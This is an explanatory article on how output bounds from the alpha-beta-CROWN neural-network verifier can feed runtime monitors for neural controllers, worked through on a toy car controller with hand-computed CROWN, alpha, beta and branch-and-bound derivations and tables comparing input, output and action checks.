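# Using neural-network verification bounds in runtime monitors at the boundary of learned components

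## A neural network inside a verified system

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system behaves as its designers require. It works best on hand-written software that has a specification. Many cars, aircraft and robots now also contain neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data, and proofs about the rest of the machine tend not to cover the network. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) call the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved issue. They note that symbolic parts are usually easier to verify, while machine-learned parts usually scale better.

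A neural-network verifier, such as alpha-beta-CROWN, proves bounds on a network's outputs ahead of time for every input in a chosen set. A *runtime monitor* is a small program that checks a condition while the system runs and raises an alarm or intervenes when the condition fails, much as a thermostat cuts the power to an overheating boiler. Whether the verifier's bounds can serve as the monitor's conditions depends on how the network fits into the safety proof of the whole system.

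A *learned component* is a part whose behaviour comes from training, here always a neural network. Its *boundary* is the interface through which values enter and leave it. A *verified system* has a proof of safety that rests on stated assumptions about its parts and surroundings.

### What a safety proof covers

A proof holds only under stated assumptions because it concerns a model, which includes equations of motion, a description of the controller and limits on the brakes. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, explain that if the guarantee holds for the model, and the assumptions hold for the real machine in its real surroundings, then the guarantee holds for the machine. A car with worn brakes may break the assumed limits and crash, although the proof is still correct. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification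 and runtime assurance, and found that very few concerned neural networks, although networks were common in the systems under study. When a guarantee for such a system fails, it is hard to tell whether the network contributed.

A toy car shows what a proof looks like. It comes from Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, who use it to introduce their method before turning to highway driving. The car sits at position p on a line and must keep p positive; think of a wall at zero. A controller chooses a velocity v, which takes effect at once, and it chooses again after at most T seconds. Let T be 1. During the next second the car moves in a straight line from p towards p + v. If both ends of that stretch are positive, so is everything between them, and a choice is therefore safe when

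p + v > 0.

For a general T, the condition is p + Tv > 0. If the car starts at a positive position and every choice passes this check, its position is still positive when the next choice comes, and the same argument applies to every later choice. The set of positive positions is an *invariant*, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside.

Invariants matter because they make a guarantee hold for however long the system runs. Many tools instead compute which states a system can reach within a fixed time, often seconds. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that a cruise control's safety should not depend on the length of the trip.

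Nothing in the argument mentions how the controller picks v. The proof covers every controller whose choices pass the check, which leaves room for a network. A very small one will do:

g(p) = −0.5 · ReLU(p − 1).

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. So the network stops the car when p is 1 or less, and otherwise drives it towards the wall at a speed equal to half its distance from the point 1. For example, it outputs v = −1 at p = 3 and v = −2 at p = 5.

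### Why a trained network resists the same proof

A person can read off what a network with one ReLU does, but *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why this doesn't work for real networks. They have thousands, millions or sometimes billions of parameters. They usually come without a specification, because engineers tend to train networks for tasks where they have examples of good behaviour but no rule for it. And small changes in the surroundings, such as in the light, can alter the output of a network that is accurate on its test data.

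Network size limits verification in principle as well as in practice. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that deciding whether a network has a given property is NP-complete even for simple networks. Roughly, this means that every known method that handles all cases can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers have still improved a lot. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) names alpha-beta-CROWN, one of a family of tools that pass provable bounds through the network neuron by neuron, as the state of the art.

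### What crosses the boundary, and how to state it

The network receives a sensor reading as a vector of numbers and outputs another vector, which ordinary software turns into an action. The proof is about metres and brakes, so somebody has to define what the numbers mean, and this is easy to get wrong. The highway network of Prebet and colleagues outputs scores for braking, idling and accelerating, and the surrounding software picks the action with the highest score. In the simulator's original configuration, however, "brake" only lowered a target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. A proof about braking does not apply to that car, however good the network is. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want the interface to specify units, coordinate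 systems, timing and how unknown values are treated.

Once the meanings are settled, a *contract* can specify what the surrounding system may rely on. It pairs an assumption about the inputs with a guarantee about the outputs that must hold whenever the assumption does. Verifiers check properties of nearly this form. Given a network f, an input condition P and an output condition Q, a verifier checks whether Q(f(x)) is true for every x that makes P(x) true. Cordeiro and colleagues illustrate this with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose networks take measurements of a nearby intruder and output one of five pieces of advice. One of its contracts is that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".

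For the toy car, suppose the assumption is that p lies between 0 and 5. If a verifier has proved its result for every input in that interval, the interval is the *verified region*. With several inputs, the region is usually a box, with one interval per input. The guarantee might be that v lies between −2 and 0. This is an *output bound*, a limit on the output that has been proved for the whole verified region.

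How far to trust a bound depends on two properties of the verifier. It is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it accepts. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines both terms in much the same way. If a verifier reports that v is at least −2.5 on the interval from 0 to 5, the bound is loose but true, so the report is sound. A report that v is at least −1 would be unsound, because g(5) = −2. In fact, v is always at least −2, but a verifier that can prove no bound tighter than −2.5 cannot confirm this. *FAME* (2026) describes the result as a "don't know" state, in which the property is true but the tool cannot prove it. A complete verifier would eventually prove it, though this may take a long time. Incompleteness adds effort and leaves questions open, but safety requires soundness, because an unsound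 verifier can put a false statement into the proof.

### Three ways to treat the network in the proof

The most cautious approach is to assume nothing about the network's output. If the rest of the system is safe whatever the network outputs, the network needs no analysis. This works for a network that sets the cabin temperature, but not for the one in the toy car, which could output v = −5 at p = 1 and send the car through the wall.

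Păsăreanu and colleagues derived a runtime monitor from a worst-case analysis of TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate an aeroplane's distance from the centre line and its angle to it. They left the network out of the analysis, let its estimates be arbitrarily wrong, and computed the weakest condition on the sequence of estimates that still kept the plane within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. The condition is a state machine with 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft, and it can run as a monitor on the network's output. The monitor can raise false alarms because it has no access to the plane's true position and so has to reject sequences that might have been harmless. In their probabilistic model, the chance of at least one violation tended towards 1 as the run got longer, for both a more accurate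 and a less accurate network.

**The monitor can check each output as it appears.** It tests the network's choice against the condition from the safety proof and, if the choice fails, replaces it with the *fallback*, a simple action already proved safe. For the toy car, the fallback is v = 0, because a car standing still at a positive position stays there. *GURU* (2026) traces this pattern, known as the Simplex architecture, to work by Sha in 2001, and lists later uses in flight control and spacecraft. A fallback can also be forceful. Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

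Prebet and colleagues tested their highway-driving network in 1,000 simulated runs behind a car that braked hard. Every run started from a state where a crash was avoidable. The network alone crashed in 996 runs. With a monitor and fallback, it crashed in none, and its average simulator reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47. A variant that picks the network's highest-ranked safe action also had no crashes.

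At run time, the monitor must finish its check before the action is due, and it needs a trustworthy measurement of p. It also needs a fallback, and some systems have no obvious one. Each intervention overrides the network trained to make the decision. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which the monitor is so strict that every input triggers a warning, and the network is safe but performs badly.

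The third treatment **proves before deployment** that the network never makes an unsafe choice. For the toy car, the proof has two cases. If p is between 0 and 1, the network outputs 0, so p + v = p, which is positive. If p is above 1, then p + v = p − 0.5(p − 1) = 0.5p + 0.5, which is also positive. Every choice passes the monitor's check, so the car could do without the monitor.

Prebet and colleagues needed 3.6 hours of computation to find that their first highway network was unsafe. They then changed the training so that the cars around it braked more often, and shrank the network to two layers of 16 neurons. The new network drove 1,000 test runs behind braking cars without a crash. Verification took 1.9 hours and still found 11,059 input regions where the network could choose an unsafe action, and simulations started from those regions produced thousands of crashes. A few of these came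 from the simulator's coarse time steps, but almost all remained with finer ones. The test runs had missed many unsafe cases, which is a strong argument for proof. However, a proof may not be available, because the property may be false. A successful proof also covers only the network that was verified, so a retrained network has to be verified again.

### From the network to the car

The property in the two-line proof above, p + v > 0, describes where the car ends up. A fact about the network alone can be true without showing that the car is safe. For example, the earlier bound correctly places v between −2 and 0 for every p from 0 to 5. Any velocity in that range is harmless at p = 4, but at p = 1 a velocity of −2 would put the car at −1. The bound alone does not rule this out, although the network in fact outputs 0 there.

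The car can also hit the wall with the network unchanged if the controller updates its output only every 3 seconds. At p = 4 the network outputs −1.5, and three seconds later the car's position is −0.5, which is behind the wall. Every theorem about g still holds, because those theorems don't describe how the car moves.

ACAS Xu shows the same thing at full scale. Its designers had compressed a large table of advice into 45 small networks, and most of the verification research on them studied contracts like the one about the intruder straight ahead. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, added the motion of the aircraft. They assumed conditions favorable to the networks, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. Their search still usually needed less than a minute to find a case where the two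 aircraft came within 500 feet of each other. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the networks' advice turned it back in. Random testing would rarely have found such cases, since only about 17 of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude were unsafe.

The researchers seem simply to have been verifying the wrong contracts. Teuber and colleagues argue that analysing the network alone cannot justify the safety of the system, because it ignores the physical feedback loop. But they take the network's contract from the system's safety proof, and a contract of that kind does carry over to the car.

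However, a verifier most readily produces simpler bounds, such as "v is between −2 and 0 whenever p is between 0 and 5". The car needs p + v > 0 in every state it can reach, including states outside that interval. Can such bounds, computed before the car sets off, give a monitor conditions strong enough to keep the car's proof valid, and what must the monitor still check while the car is moving?

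## How alpha-beta-CROWN computes output bounds

The bound "v is between −2 and 0" could not rule out a crash close to the wall because it sets the same limits at p = 1 as at p = 4. To get intervals like this, alpha-beta-CROWN first computes a more useful *affine bound*, a limit of the form a·p + b, which changes with the input. The car network is small enough that we can follow the whole computation by hand, using the box in which p lies between 0.5 and 3.

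CROWN, the oldest part of the tool, comes from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018). Later papers added the alpha and the beta. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial for control engineers on the current tool.

### The graph, and the range of each neuron's input

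The tool takes a function in the form of a *computation graph*, in which every node performs one simple operation and every edge carries a result to the next node. The car network needs three operations. It subtracts 1 from p, applies ReLU, and multiplies by −0.5:

z = p − 1, h = ReLU(z), v = −0.5h.

The first and last steps are affine, so bounds pass through them without loss. Only the ReLU can loosen the bounds, and how much it does depends on the range of z. If z keeps the same sign throughout the box, the ReLU is linear over that range and needs no approximation. A neuron whose input can have either sign is called *unstable*. Here z runs from −0.5 to 2, so the car's only neuron is unstable.

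In a deeper network these ranges take some work. The cheapest method pushes intervals forward through the graph, but it treats all values as independent. To see the damage, take a second, rather silly network that subtracts a neuron from its identical twin:

d(p) = ReLU(p − 1) − ReLU(p − 1).

Its output is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives each term the range [0, 2], so it gives their difference the range [−2, 2]. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, warn that such bounds can be very loose. The tutorial's preferred method treats each neuron's input as the output of a smaller network and runs the full procedure described below on that network. The recursion stops at the network's input, whose range is the box.

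### Two lines around a ReLU

For an unstable neuron whose input lies between l and u, the verifier traps the ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph over the range, and because the graph bends upwards, it stays on or below that line. The lower line passes through the origin and stays on or below the graph for any slope between 0 and 1. For the car, l = −0.5 and u = 2, so the upper line is 0.8(z + 0.5). This line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the line is at 0.4 and the ReLU is 0.

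Other operations need their own pairs of lines. For a sine, the tool uses chords and tangents, depending on which way the curve bends over the range. For a product of two variables, it uses planes that touch the product at corners of the box. Any operation that has such a pair can go into the graph, and the tutorial's list includes division, tanh, softmax and the trigonometric functions.

### From the output back to the input

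The verifier now starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each quantity with an expression in earlier ones. For a lower bound on the car's velocity, start from v = −0.5h. Because h has a negative coefficient, v is smallest when h is largest, so the upper line goes in:

v ≥ −0.5 · 0.8(z + 0.5) = −0.4z − 0.2.

Replacing z with p − 1 gives

v ≥ −0.4p + 0.2.

For an upper bound on v, the lower line goes in instead, and v ≤ −0.5α(p − 1).

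A layer with many neurons works in the same way. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of ReLUs with weights cᵢ and inputs yᵢ, and all of them are unstable. To bound the sum from below, the verifier uses the lower line wherever the weight is positive and the upper line wherever it is negative:

Σ cᵢ ReLU(yᵢ) ≥ Σ₍cᵢ≥0₎ cᵢ αᵢ yᵢ + Σ₍cᵢ<0₎ cᵢ · uᵢ/(uᵢ − lᵢ) · (yᵢ − lᵢ).

Each yᵢ is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, so the verifier substitutes that function, collects the coefficients and replaces the next layer of ReLUs with linear bounds. It repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. Replacing a ReLU can lower the expression but never raise it, so the final expression is a lower bound everywhere in the box. Xu and colleagues proved this for general computation graphs, and their library, auto_LiRPA, derives the bounds automatically for a given network. One pass takes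 about as long as computing a gradient, according to Li and colleagues.

What remains is to find the lowest value of an affine function over a box, and no search is necessary. If an input's coefficient is positive, put the input at the lower end of its interval, and if the coefficient is negative, put it at the upper end. For a bound a·x + b over a box with sides from ℓᵢ to uᵢ, this gives

Σ₍aᵢ≥0₎ aᵢ ℓᵢ + Σ₍aᵢ<0₎ aᵢ uᵢ + b.

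The car's lower bound, −0.4p + 0.2, falls as p grows, so its minimum is at p = 3, where it equals −1. The network also outputs −1 there, so the lower end of the interval is exact.

The backward pass also does much better than interval arithmetic on the twin neurons. The first term gets the lower line and the second gets the upper line, which gives

d ≥ αz − 0.8(z + 0.5) = (α − 0.8)z − 0.4.

With α = 0.8, z drops out and the lower bound on d rises from −2 to −0.4. Most of the error cancels because both terms are expressed in the same z.

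### What alpha optimises

The upper end of the car's interval depends on α. With α = 1, the bound is −0.5p + 0.5, which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. This bound can't rule out that the car sometimes backs away from the wall, which it never does. With α = 0, the bound is 0, which is exact because the network outputs 0 whenever p is at most 1. So the output interval is [−1, 0].

A real network has a separate α for each unstable neuron, too many to pick by hand. The original CROWN set them by a rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treated them as adjustable parameters and improved them with gradient steps, much as training adjusts a network's weights. For the car, the upper end of the interval is 0.25α, so its gradient with respect to α is positive and each step moves α down towards 0. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so if the optimiser stops early or works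 poorly, the bound may be loose but still holds.

The alphas also affect the ranges l and u of neurons in later layers, because the verifier computes those ranges with the same backward pass. Better alphas in early layers narrow the later ranges, which brings the lines there closer together. The method can therefore give tighter bounds than linear programming, a slower and more general way to optimise over linear constraints. A linear-programming solver finds the best bound for fixed ranges, but it can't improve the ranges as it runs.

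The optimiser chooses α to give the best worst-case bound over the whole box, but for a runtime monitor, another α can give a tighter bound at a particular input. At p = 3, the optimiser's choice of α = 0 gives v ≤ 0, while α = 1 gives v ≤ −1, which is exact. Both bounds are valid, so a user can keep both and take the smaller one at each input. In this small example, the smaller of 0 and −0.5(p − 1) equals the network's output g(p) at every p.

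### Branch and bound

The bound of −0.4 is too loose to prove that d(p) > −0.2, even though this is true. No choice of α helps, because the error comes from drawing the lines around each neuron separately. The verifier therefore uses *branch and bound*. It splits the problem into smaller cases, bounds each one, and splits the cases it hasn't proved again.

We can cut the box [0.5, 3] in the middle, at 1.75. In the upper half, z is always positive, both neurons copy their input, and the bound is exactly 0. In the lower half, z runs from −0.5 to 0.75. The upper line becomes 0.6(z + 0.5), and the bound rises from −0.4 to −0.3, which is still below the required −0.2. We therefore cut this half again, at 1.125. The piece from 1.125 to 1.75 has a bound of 0, and the piece from 0.5 to 1.125 has a bound of −0.1. The bounds for all three pieces are above −0.2, so the property holds on the whole box.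 The bound for the box is the lowest of the bounds for its pieces, here −0.1.

With several inputs, the verifier has to choose which side of the box to cut. The tutorial describes a simple rule, which cuts the longest side, and a second rule, which multiplies each side's length by the absolute value of its coefficient aᵢ and cuts the side with the largest product, because the affine bound varies most along that side. A graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of pieces at once.

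Splitting the input box suits controllers with a handful of inputs. An image has thousands, and Xu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the computation this splitting requires grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For networks with that many inputs, the verifier splits neurons instead. It picks an unstable neuron and handles the inputs that give z ≥ 0 separately from those that give z < 0. In each case the neuron's output is a linear function of z.

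### What beta adds

Splitting neurons creates a difficulty because some of the resulting cases may not correspond to any input. For example, splitting both twin neurons makes four cases. If both are on, the output is z − z = 0, and if both are off, it is 0 − 0 = 0. If only the first is on, the output is z, and if only the second is on, it is −z. No input produces these last two cases, since the twins always receive the same z.

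Plain bound propagation does not detect this. It replaces each split ReLU with the correct linear function but drops the condition under which that function is correct. So in the third case it takes the minimum of z over the whole box, −0.5, and in the fourth it takes the minimum of −z, which is −2. The overall bound is the lowest of the four, so splitting has worsened it from −0.4 to −2. *Fast and Complete* proves that branch and bound with plain bound propagation is incomplete for this reason. Its solution was to call a linear-programming solver for the cases that bound propagation could not resolve.

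Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to keep the condition inside the fast method. Take the third case, where the output is z and the condition on the first neuron is z ≥ 0. Choose any number β ≥ 0 and subtract βz from the output. Wherever the condition holds, this can only lower the value, so a lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the output in that case. The new expression is (1 − β)z, and the verifier can minimise it over the whole box as before:

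- β = 0 gives −0.5, the plain bound.
- β = 0.5 gives −0.25.
- β = 1 gives 0.
- β = 2 gives −2, which is true but useless.

In the fourth case, the condition on the first neuron is z < 0, so the verifier adds βz instead of subtracting it, and β = 1 again gives a bound of 0. All four cases now have this bound, which is exact.

Readers who know optimisation will recognise β as a Lagrange multiplier, a price on breaking a condition. A network gets one for each split neuron, and the verifier carries the extra terms back to the input along with everything else. The general bound is

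min f(x) ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of [ min over x in the box of (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c ],

where the minimum on the left covers only the inputs that satisfy the split conditions. The vector a and the constant c come from the ordinary backward pass, while P and q carry the split conditions back to the input. As with α, every permitted value gives a true bound, so gradient steps can tune β without any risk to soundness. If the conditions of a case contradict each other by some margin, the bound can rise without limit as the betas grow. Once it exceeds an output that the network is known to produce, the verifier can discard the case as impossible.

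Each case in branch and bound has alphas for the neurons that are still unstable and betas for the split ones, and the verifier tunes them together. Wang and colleagues used 20 gradient steps. They also kept most of the neuron ranges at their initial values and updated only those of the split neurons. This makes each bound looser but lets the verifier process many more cases in the same time, which worked better on most of their networks.

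### When the method is complete

Splitting all N unstable neurons in a network produces at most 2ᴺ cases. In each case every ReLU is linear, so the whole network is affine, and the best β gives its exact minimum under the split conditions. Wang and colleagues conclude that branch and bound with beta is sound and complete for ReLU networks. However, 50 unstable neurons can already produce about 10¹⁵ cases, and in practice the verifier nearly always finishes or runs out of time long before it has split every unstable neuron.

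The theorem applies to splitting neurons, not to cutting the input box at midpoints, which does not always give an exact answer. For the twin neurons, the bound went from −0.4 to −0.3 to −0.1. Further cuts bring it closer to 0 but never reach it, because the ReLU bends at p = 1 and repeatedly halving [0.5, 3] never puts a cut exactly there. This does not matter when the property holds by a clear margin, but the verifier could keep refining forever if the property only just holds.

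Splitting neurons has the same problem with curved functions such as tanh and sine, because each piece is still curved. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) extended splitting to these functions in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. Before verification starts, their method, GenBaB, searches for the cutting points that leave the smallest area between the upper and lower bounding lines, and stores them in a table. On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, GenBaB raised the share of verified properties from 4% to 60%. It stops when it has proved every case or run out of time, and Shi and colleagues do not claim that it can decide every property.

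*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes the team's own description of the current tool, which won the competition. According to that description, the tool also uses cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the straight-line approximation, and can use an exact solver for small networks. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the team described an addition called Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case that need no further work. It more than halved the running time on one kind of control problem.

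### Asking for a bound and asking for a verdict

In the tutorial, a user writes the computation graph as an ordinary program in PyTorch, a common neural-network library, and then calls one of several functions, two of which matter for monitors.

The function `compute_bounds` takes a box of inputs and returns lower and upper bounds on the output. The user doesn't specify a claim about the output to verify. By default, the function tightens the bounds by branch and bound for up to 360 seconds. The user can shorten this, and a limit of one iteration gives the plain CROWN bound almost immediately. The option `return_linear_bounds` adds the coefficients of the affine bounds.

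The function `verify` takes a box and a claim, such as g(p) > −1.1, and returns a verdict. The tool first looks for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting points. If it finds none, it tries a single pass of bound propagation, and if that also fails, it starts branch and bound. It can drop a piece of the box as soon as the bound on that piece proves the claim, even if the bound is loose. Reaching a verdict can therefore take far less computation than finding a tight interval. However, the verdict applies only to the claim the user specified, so a new threshold may need a new run.

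The interface accepts only strict inequalities for outputs, and the car network outputs exactly 0 for every p up to 1, so the claim v < 0 is false, although v ≤ 0 is true. The tutorial handles a similar case by checking whether a quantity is below 0.000001.

The box can also be inconvenient, because the set of states that matters often has another shape. The tutorial's solution is to verify an implication over a box that surrounds the set. "If x is in the set, then the output is acceptable" is equivalent to "x is outside the set, or the output is acceptable", and the tool accepts claims joined with "or" and "and". It proves an "or" claim on a piece of the box if either half holds throughout that piece.

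**The same graph can include the plant's equations.** The *plant* is the physical system under control, such as the car. The graph in the tutorial's first example computes the next state as x + 0.1 · NN(x), where x is the current state and NN is a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. Given that x is between −1 and 1, `compute_bounds` returns limits on the state one step later. Chaining such steps gives limits further ahead.

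For the toy car, the next position is p + v, so the graph needs one more node that adds p to the network's output. The backward pass then adds p's two coefficients, one from the direct path and one from the path through the network, before it takes the minimum over the box. The bound therefore uses the same p for both terms, which the proof that the car is safe will need. Bounding v alone and adding p afterwards would let the worst cases for v and p occur at different values of p.

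### What the user can take away

The results come in four forms, shown here for the car network g and the twin neurons d on the box from 0.5 to 3.

| Result | Example | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric interval | −1 ≤ g(p) ≤ 0 | Same limits at every p in the box |
| Affine bounds | −0.4p + 0.2 ≤ g(p) ≤ 0 | Limits vary with p but hold only in the box |
| Verdict | g(p) > −1.1 is verified; g(p) > −0.9 is falsified by p = 3 | Settles one claim |
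| Finished sub-boxes | d(p) > −0.2 on [0.5, 1.125], [1.125, 1.75] and [1.75, 3] | The user has to record them |

At p = 1, where the network outputs 0, the interval's lower bound on velocity is −1 and the affine lower bound is −0.2. The affine bound can be false outside the box. At p = 5, it gives v ≥ −1.8, but the network outputs −2.

The sub-boxes are a by-product of verification, and the tutorial's algorithm does not keep them. Once the verifier proves a piece, the algorithm removes it from the list of open pieces without storing it, so a user who wants a record has to add one. The record is most useful when the verifier has split the inputs, because checking whether an input lies in a box only requires comparing it with the box's sides. Splitting neurons produces sets such as "all inputs for which neuron 17 is on", and checking membership in those requires computing the neuron's input.

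A "falsified" verdict is the easiest to check, because it comes with an input that breaks the claim, and the user can run the network on that input. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers of the 2026 competition used this check when two tools disagreed, requiring the tool that reported a violation to supply a valid counterexample. Rounding can still change the result in borderline cases. A "verified" verdict has no similarly simple check, so the user has to trust the tool.

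### Why larger boxes give looser bounds

The height of the upper line above the ReLU at z = 0 is −l·u/(u − l), which is 0.4 for p from 0.5 to 3. For p from 0 to 5, z runs from −1 to 4, and the height doubles to 0.8. The car's lower bound becomes v ≥ −0.4p, which at p = 1 allows −0.4 instead of −0.2. The interval for this box is still exact, [−2, 0], so a user who looked only at the interval would not notice that the linear bound had loosened. For the twin neurons, the interval itself loosens, and its lower end drops from −0.4 to −0.8.

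In larger networks, a wider box also makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds its own error. These errors compound, because loose bounds in one layer widen the ranges in the next, where the lines must span a longer stretch of the ReLU. Smaller boxes reduce these errors, which is why branch and bound works, but more of them are needed to cover the same region.

### What "unknown" means

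If the tool can't prove a claim or find a counterexample within the time limit, it returns "unknown", which means the claim may be true or false.

A claim that the verifier fails to prove is often true. Wang and colleagues tested a small network that recognises handwritten digits on 1,000 images, checking whether any small change to each image could alter the network's answer. A single pass of plain CROWN proved 15.8% of the images safe. Adding beta and branch and bound raised this to 72.7%, and attacks on the network showed that the true share was at most 73.2%. The single pass therefore failed to prove a true claim for more than half of the images. A monitor designer still has to treat an "unknown" claim as unproved, not as probably true, because the proportion that are true depends on the network and the type of claim, and a search that finds no counterexample doesn't show that none exists.

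The bounds from an unfinished run are sound, however early it stopped, because the lowest bound over all the pieces holds for the whole box. Every piece that the run finished also stays proved. If the run on the twin neurons had stopped after one cut, the verdict on d(p) > −0.2 would have been "unknown", but the claim would have been proved for p from 1.75 to 3. For p from 0.5 to 1.75, the user would have had the weaker guarantee that d(p) is at least −0.3.

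## Combining a bound with input, output and action checks

A monitor can make use of a proved bound through a short inference. Suppose the car is at p = 0.6 and the network is about to choose a velocity. The next step is safe if these statements hold:

- The input lies in the verified region, here the box from 0.5 to 3.
- The bound is sound, so for every input in the region, the network's output lies within the bound.
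- Every output within the bound is safe for its input. For the car, this means that p + v > 0 for every p in the box and every velocity v that the bound allows at that p.

The network's choice is then one of the velocities that the bound allows, and all of those are safe. Write B for the region and O(x) for the set of outputs that the bound allows at input x. The rule is:

if x ∈ B,
and g(y) ∈ O(y) for all y ∈ B,
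and (y, v) is safe for all y ∈ B and v ∈ O(y),
then (x, g(x)) is safe.

The rule's premises come from different sources. The verifier supplies the bound and guarantees its soundness. The designer can prove before the car sets off that all the allowed outputs are safe, because that statement covers the whole region and contains no measurement. Only the location of the input changes from moment to moment. The rule also requires x to be the car's real position and the value that reaches the motor to be the g(x) that the verifier analysed.

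Păsăreanu and colleagues start from a similar rule in their TaxiNet study: the whole system is safe if the network's outputs always satisfy an assumption A and the rest of the system is safe whenever they do. They did not prove that the outputs always satisfy A, and use a monitor in place of that premise.

### Why the interval fails and the affine bound succeeds

Like the earlier interval for the larger box, −1 ≤ v ≤ 0 leaves out how the output depends on the input. It therefore allows v = −1 at p = 0.5, which would put the car at −0.5, although the network outputs −1 only at p = 3.

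*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) describes the same loss in methods that predict where a controlled system can go. Some of these methods insert the network's full output range into the equations of motion. This assumes the worst output in every state, so the calculation omits any benefit from the network's reacting to the state. The paper instead combines affine bounds on the network with bounds on how strongly the motion responds to each variable, and tests this approach on a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

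For the car, the remedy takes one line:

p + g(p) ≥ p + (−0.4p + 0.2) = 0.6p + 0.2 ≥ 0.5.

The smallest value occurs at p = 0.5, so every step from the box ends at least 0.5 from the wall.

Splitting the box at 1.5 also works, even with plain intervals. For p from 0.5 to 1.5, the velocity lies between −0.25 and 0, so the next position is at least 0.25. For p from 1.5 to 3, the velocity lies between −1 and −0.25, so the next position is at least 0.5. Giving each piece its own interval restores a rough link between input and output. Any cut between 1 and 2 would work, including the midpoint at 1.75, where branch and bound would split the box. The midpoint leaves a margin of only 0.125, however. With a split box, the monitor has to find the piece that contains p and look up its interval, whereas an affine bound is a single formula.

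The designer can instead use the verifier to check whether p + g(p) is always positive. That one query covers both the soundness of the bound and the safety of the outputs, but it produces no limits on v for an output check to use.

### What each check tests

The *input check* compares the current input with the sides of the verified region. It directly tests the premise that the input is in the region, and it can run before the network does.

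The *output check* compares the network's actual output with the bound. The output must lie within the bound if the input is in the region, the bound is sound, and the machine is correctly running the network that the verifier analysed, so an output outside the bound means that at least one of these assumptions is false.

The *action check* tests the conclusion directly, without checking the premises. Its condition, here p + v > 0, comes from the system's safety proof, and the check needs no information about the network.

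No check tests whether every output within the bound is safe, because the designer has already proved this from the region, the bound and the model of the car.

The checks react differently to the same fault. In the table, the interval check requires −1 ≤ v ≤ 0 and the affine check requires −0.4p + 0.2 ≤ v ≤ 0. The "wrong weights" belong to a retrained network that someone installed without verifying it. This network drives towards p = 1 faster than the original, at v = −0.8 · ReLU(p − 1).

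| Situation | Input check | Interval check | Affine check | Action check | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works: p = 2, v = −0.5 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1.5 |
| Corrupted output: p = 0.6, v = −0.9 | pass | pass | alarm | alarm | −0.3 (crash) |
| Wrong weights: p = 2, v = −0.8 | pass | pass | alarm | pass | 1.2 |
| Outside the region: p = 5, v = −2 | alarm | alarm | alarm | pass | 3 |
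| Output stuck at zero: p = 3, v = 0 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 3 |
| Wrong reading: p = 0.4, sensor reports 2.4, v = −0.7 | pass | pass | pass | pass | −0.3 (crash) |

### What an alarm means

The output check never fires if the bound is sound, the input is in the region, and the machine runs the verified network correctly. An alarm therefore proves that at least one of these assumptions is false. Someone may have installed the wrong weights, a memory fault may have changed a number, the input may be outside the region, or the verifier may have a bug. If the input check also runs and passes, the fault must be in the network, the hardware or the bound.

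The output check is a poor substitute for the input check, though. At p = 0.3 the car is outside the box, but the network outputs 0, which passes the interval check.

An alarm from the output check does not prove that the car is in danger. With the wrong weights, a step from any p above 1 ends at 0.2p + 0.8, which is positive, so the action check never fires. The car is safe by luck, since nobody has verified this network. Of the three checks, only the output check detects the mix-up. A tighter bound can detect it sooner, because the affine check fires whenever p is above 1.5 and the interval check only when p is above 2.25.

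Very tight bounds can cause false alarms. At p = 0.5, the upper and lower affine bounds are both exactly 0, so a rounding error of one billionth could trigger one. The designer has to widen the limits slightly, and the safety argument has to cover the wider limits. With a tolerance of 0.01, the car's next position is still at least 0.49.

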